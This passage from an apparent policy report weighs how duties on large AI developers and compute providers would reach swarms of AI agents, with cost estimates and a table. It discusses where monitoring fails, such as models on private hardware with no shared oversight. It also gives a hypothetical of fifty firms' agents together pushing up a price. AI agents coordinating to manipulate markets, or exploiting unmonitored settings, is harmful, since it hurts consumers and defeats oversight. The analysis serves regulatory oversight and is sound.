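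Secure hardware could in principle confirm facts about a computation without exposing a user's request. Ansari found that the technology exists in data centres but the major AI services do not yet offer it to customers. No legal framework exists for requiring such proof in a form that protects privacy.

### How the duties apply to the three cases

The table uses Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger and assumes that compute providers have to identify customers and record their usage.

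| Case | Duties on large developers | Duties on compute providers |
|---|---|---|
| Single-firm | Miss the firm unless it spends over $1 billion on AI development | Reach it if it rents chips or uses a hosted model |
| Open-weight | Miss the individual, but may cover some of the five developers | Reach the individual only if they rent computing power |
| Many-owners | May cover the developers of the underlying models, but not the market as a whole | Each provider has records only of its own customers |

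Regulating the firm works best when a large developer builds the group of models itself. If OpenAI ran thousands of copies of Luna, its cheaper model, the law could cover them no matter how little compute it took to train Luna. Whether the law would cover Moonshot AI's original swarm depends on the company's research budget.

The firm with 10,000 copies would probably spend far too little to reach the trigger, even if the law counted the cost of running its model. In theory, the work needs 45 A100 chips, which would cost about $790,000 a year at $2 an hour each. If each copy also read 25 tokens for every one it wrote, the cost would rise to about $20 million. Real chips run below their rated speed, but even at a tenth of it, the cost would be only about $200 million.

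A company that deploys AI on a much larger scale could also fall outside the sample statute, which counts only activity intended to "develop or train" models. If a company spent $3 billion a year running other developers' models and $50 million adapting them, probably only the $50 million would count. Legislators could count all spending on AI compute, which would cover this company but also a search engine that spends heavily on summarising web pages. Legislators would then need another test, such as what a company's agents can do without supervision, to decide which large deployers need stricter duties.

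### Private hardware and agents with many owners

Neither approach covers an individual who runs five downloaded models on their own hardware, because that person is not a large developer and has no compute provider. Ansari concludes that models run this way have no shared monitoring system, and that only rules for the chips themselves might address this.

A regulator could still help by requiring large developers to test an open-weight model together with other popular models before releasing it. But the developer would have to choose the combinations in advance, and the requirement would not apply to developers below the spending trigger.

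Compute providers are better placed when agents have many owners, because fifty firms might use only three or four providers. A regulator investigating a failure could start with those providers instead of contacting every firm. Ansari also found that cloud platforms could directly use ten of the twenty mechanisms as main tools of control, while a national regulator could use seven. Platforms can use more because every request to a hosted model passes through them.

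But a provider's records of individual requests may not show what the agents did together. For example, they could show that one firm's agent used a pricing tool, but not that all fifty agents had pushed up a price. To detect that, a regulator would have to combine records from several providers with market data, and would learn much more about the firms and their customers in the process.
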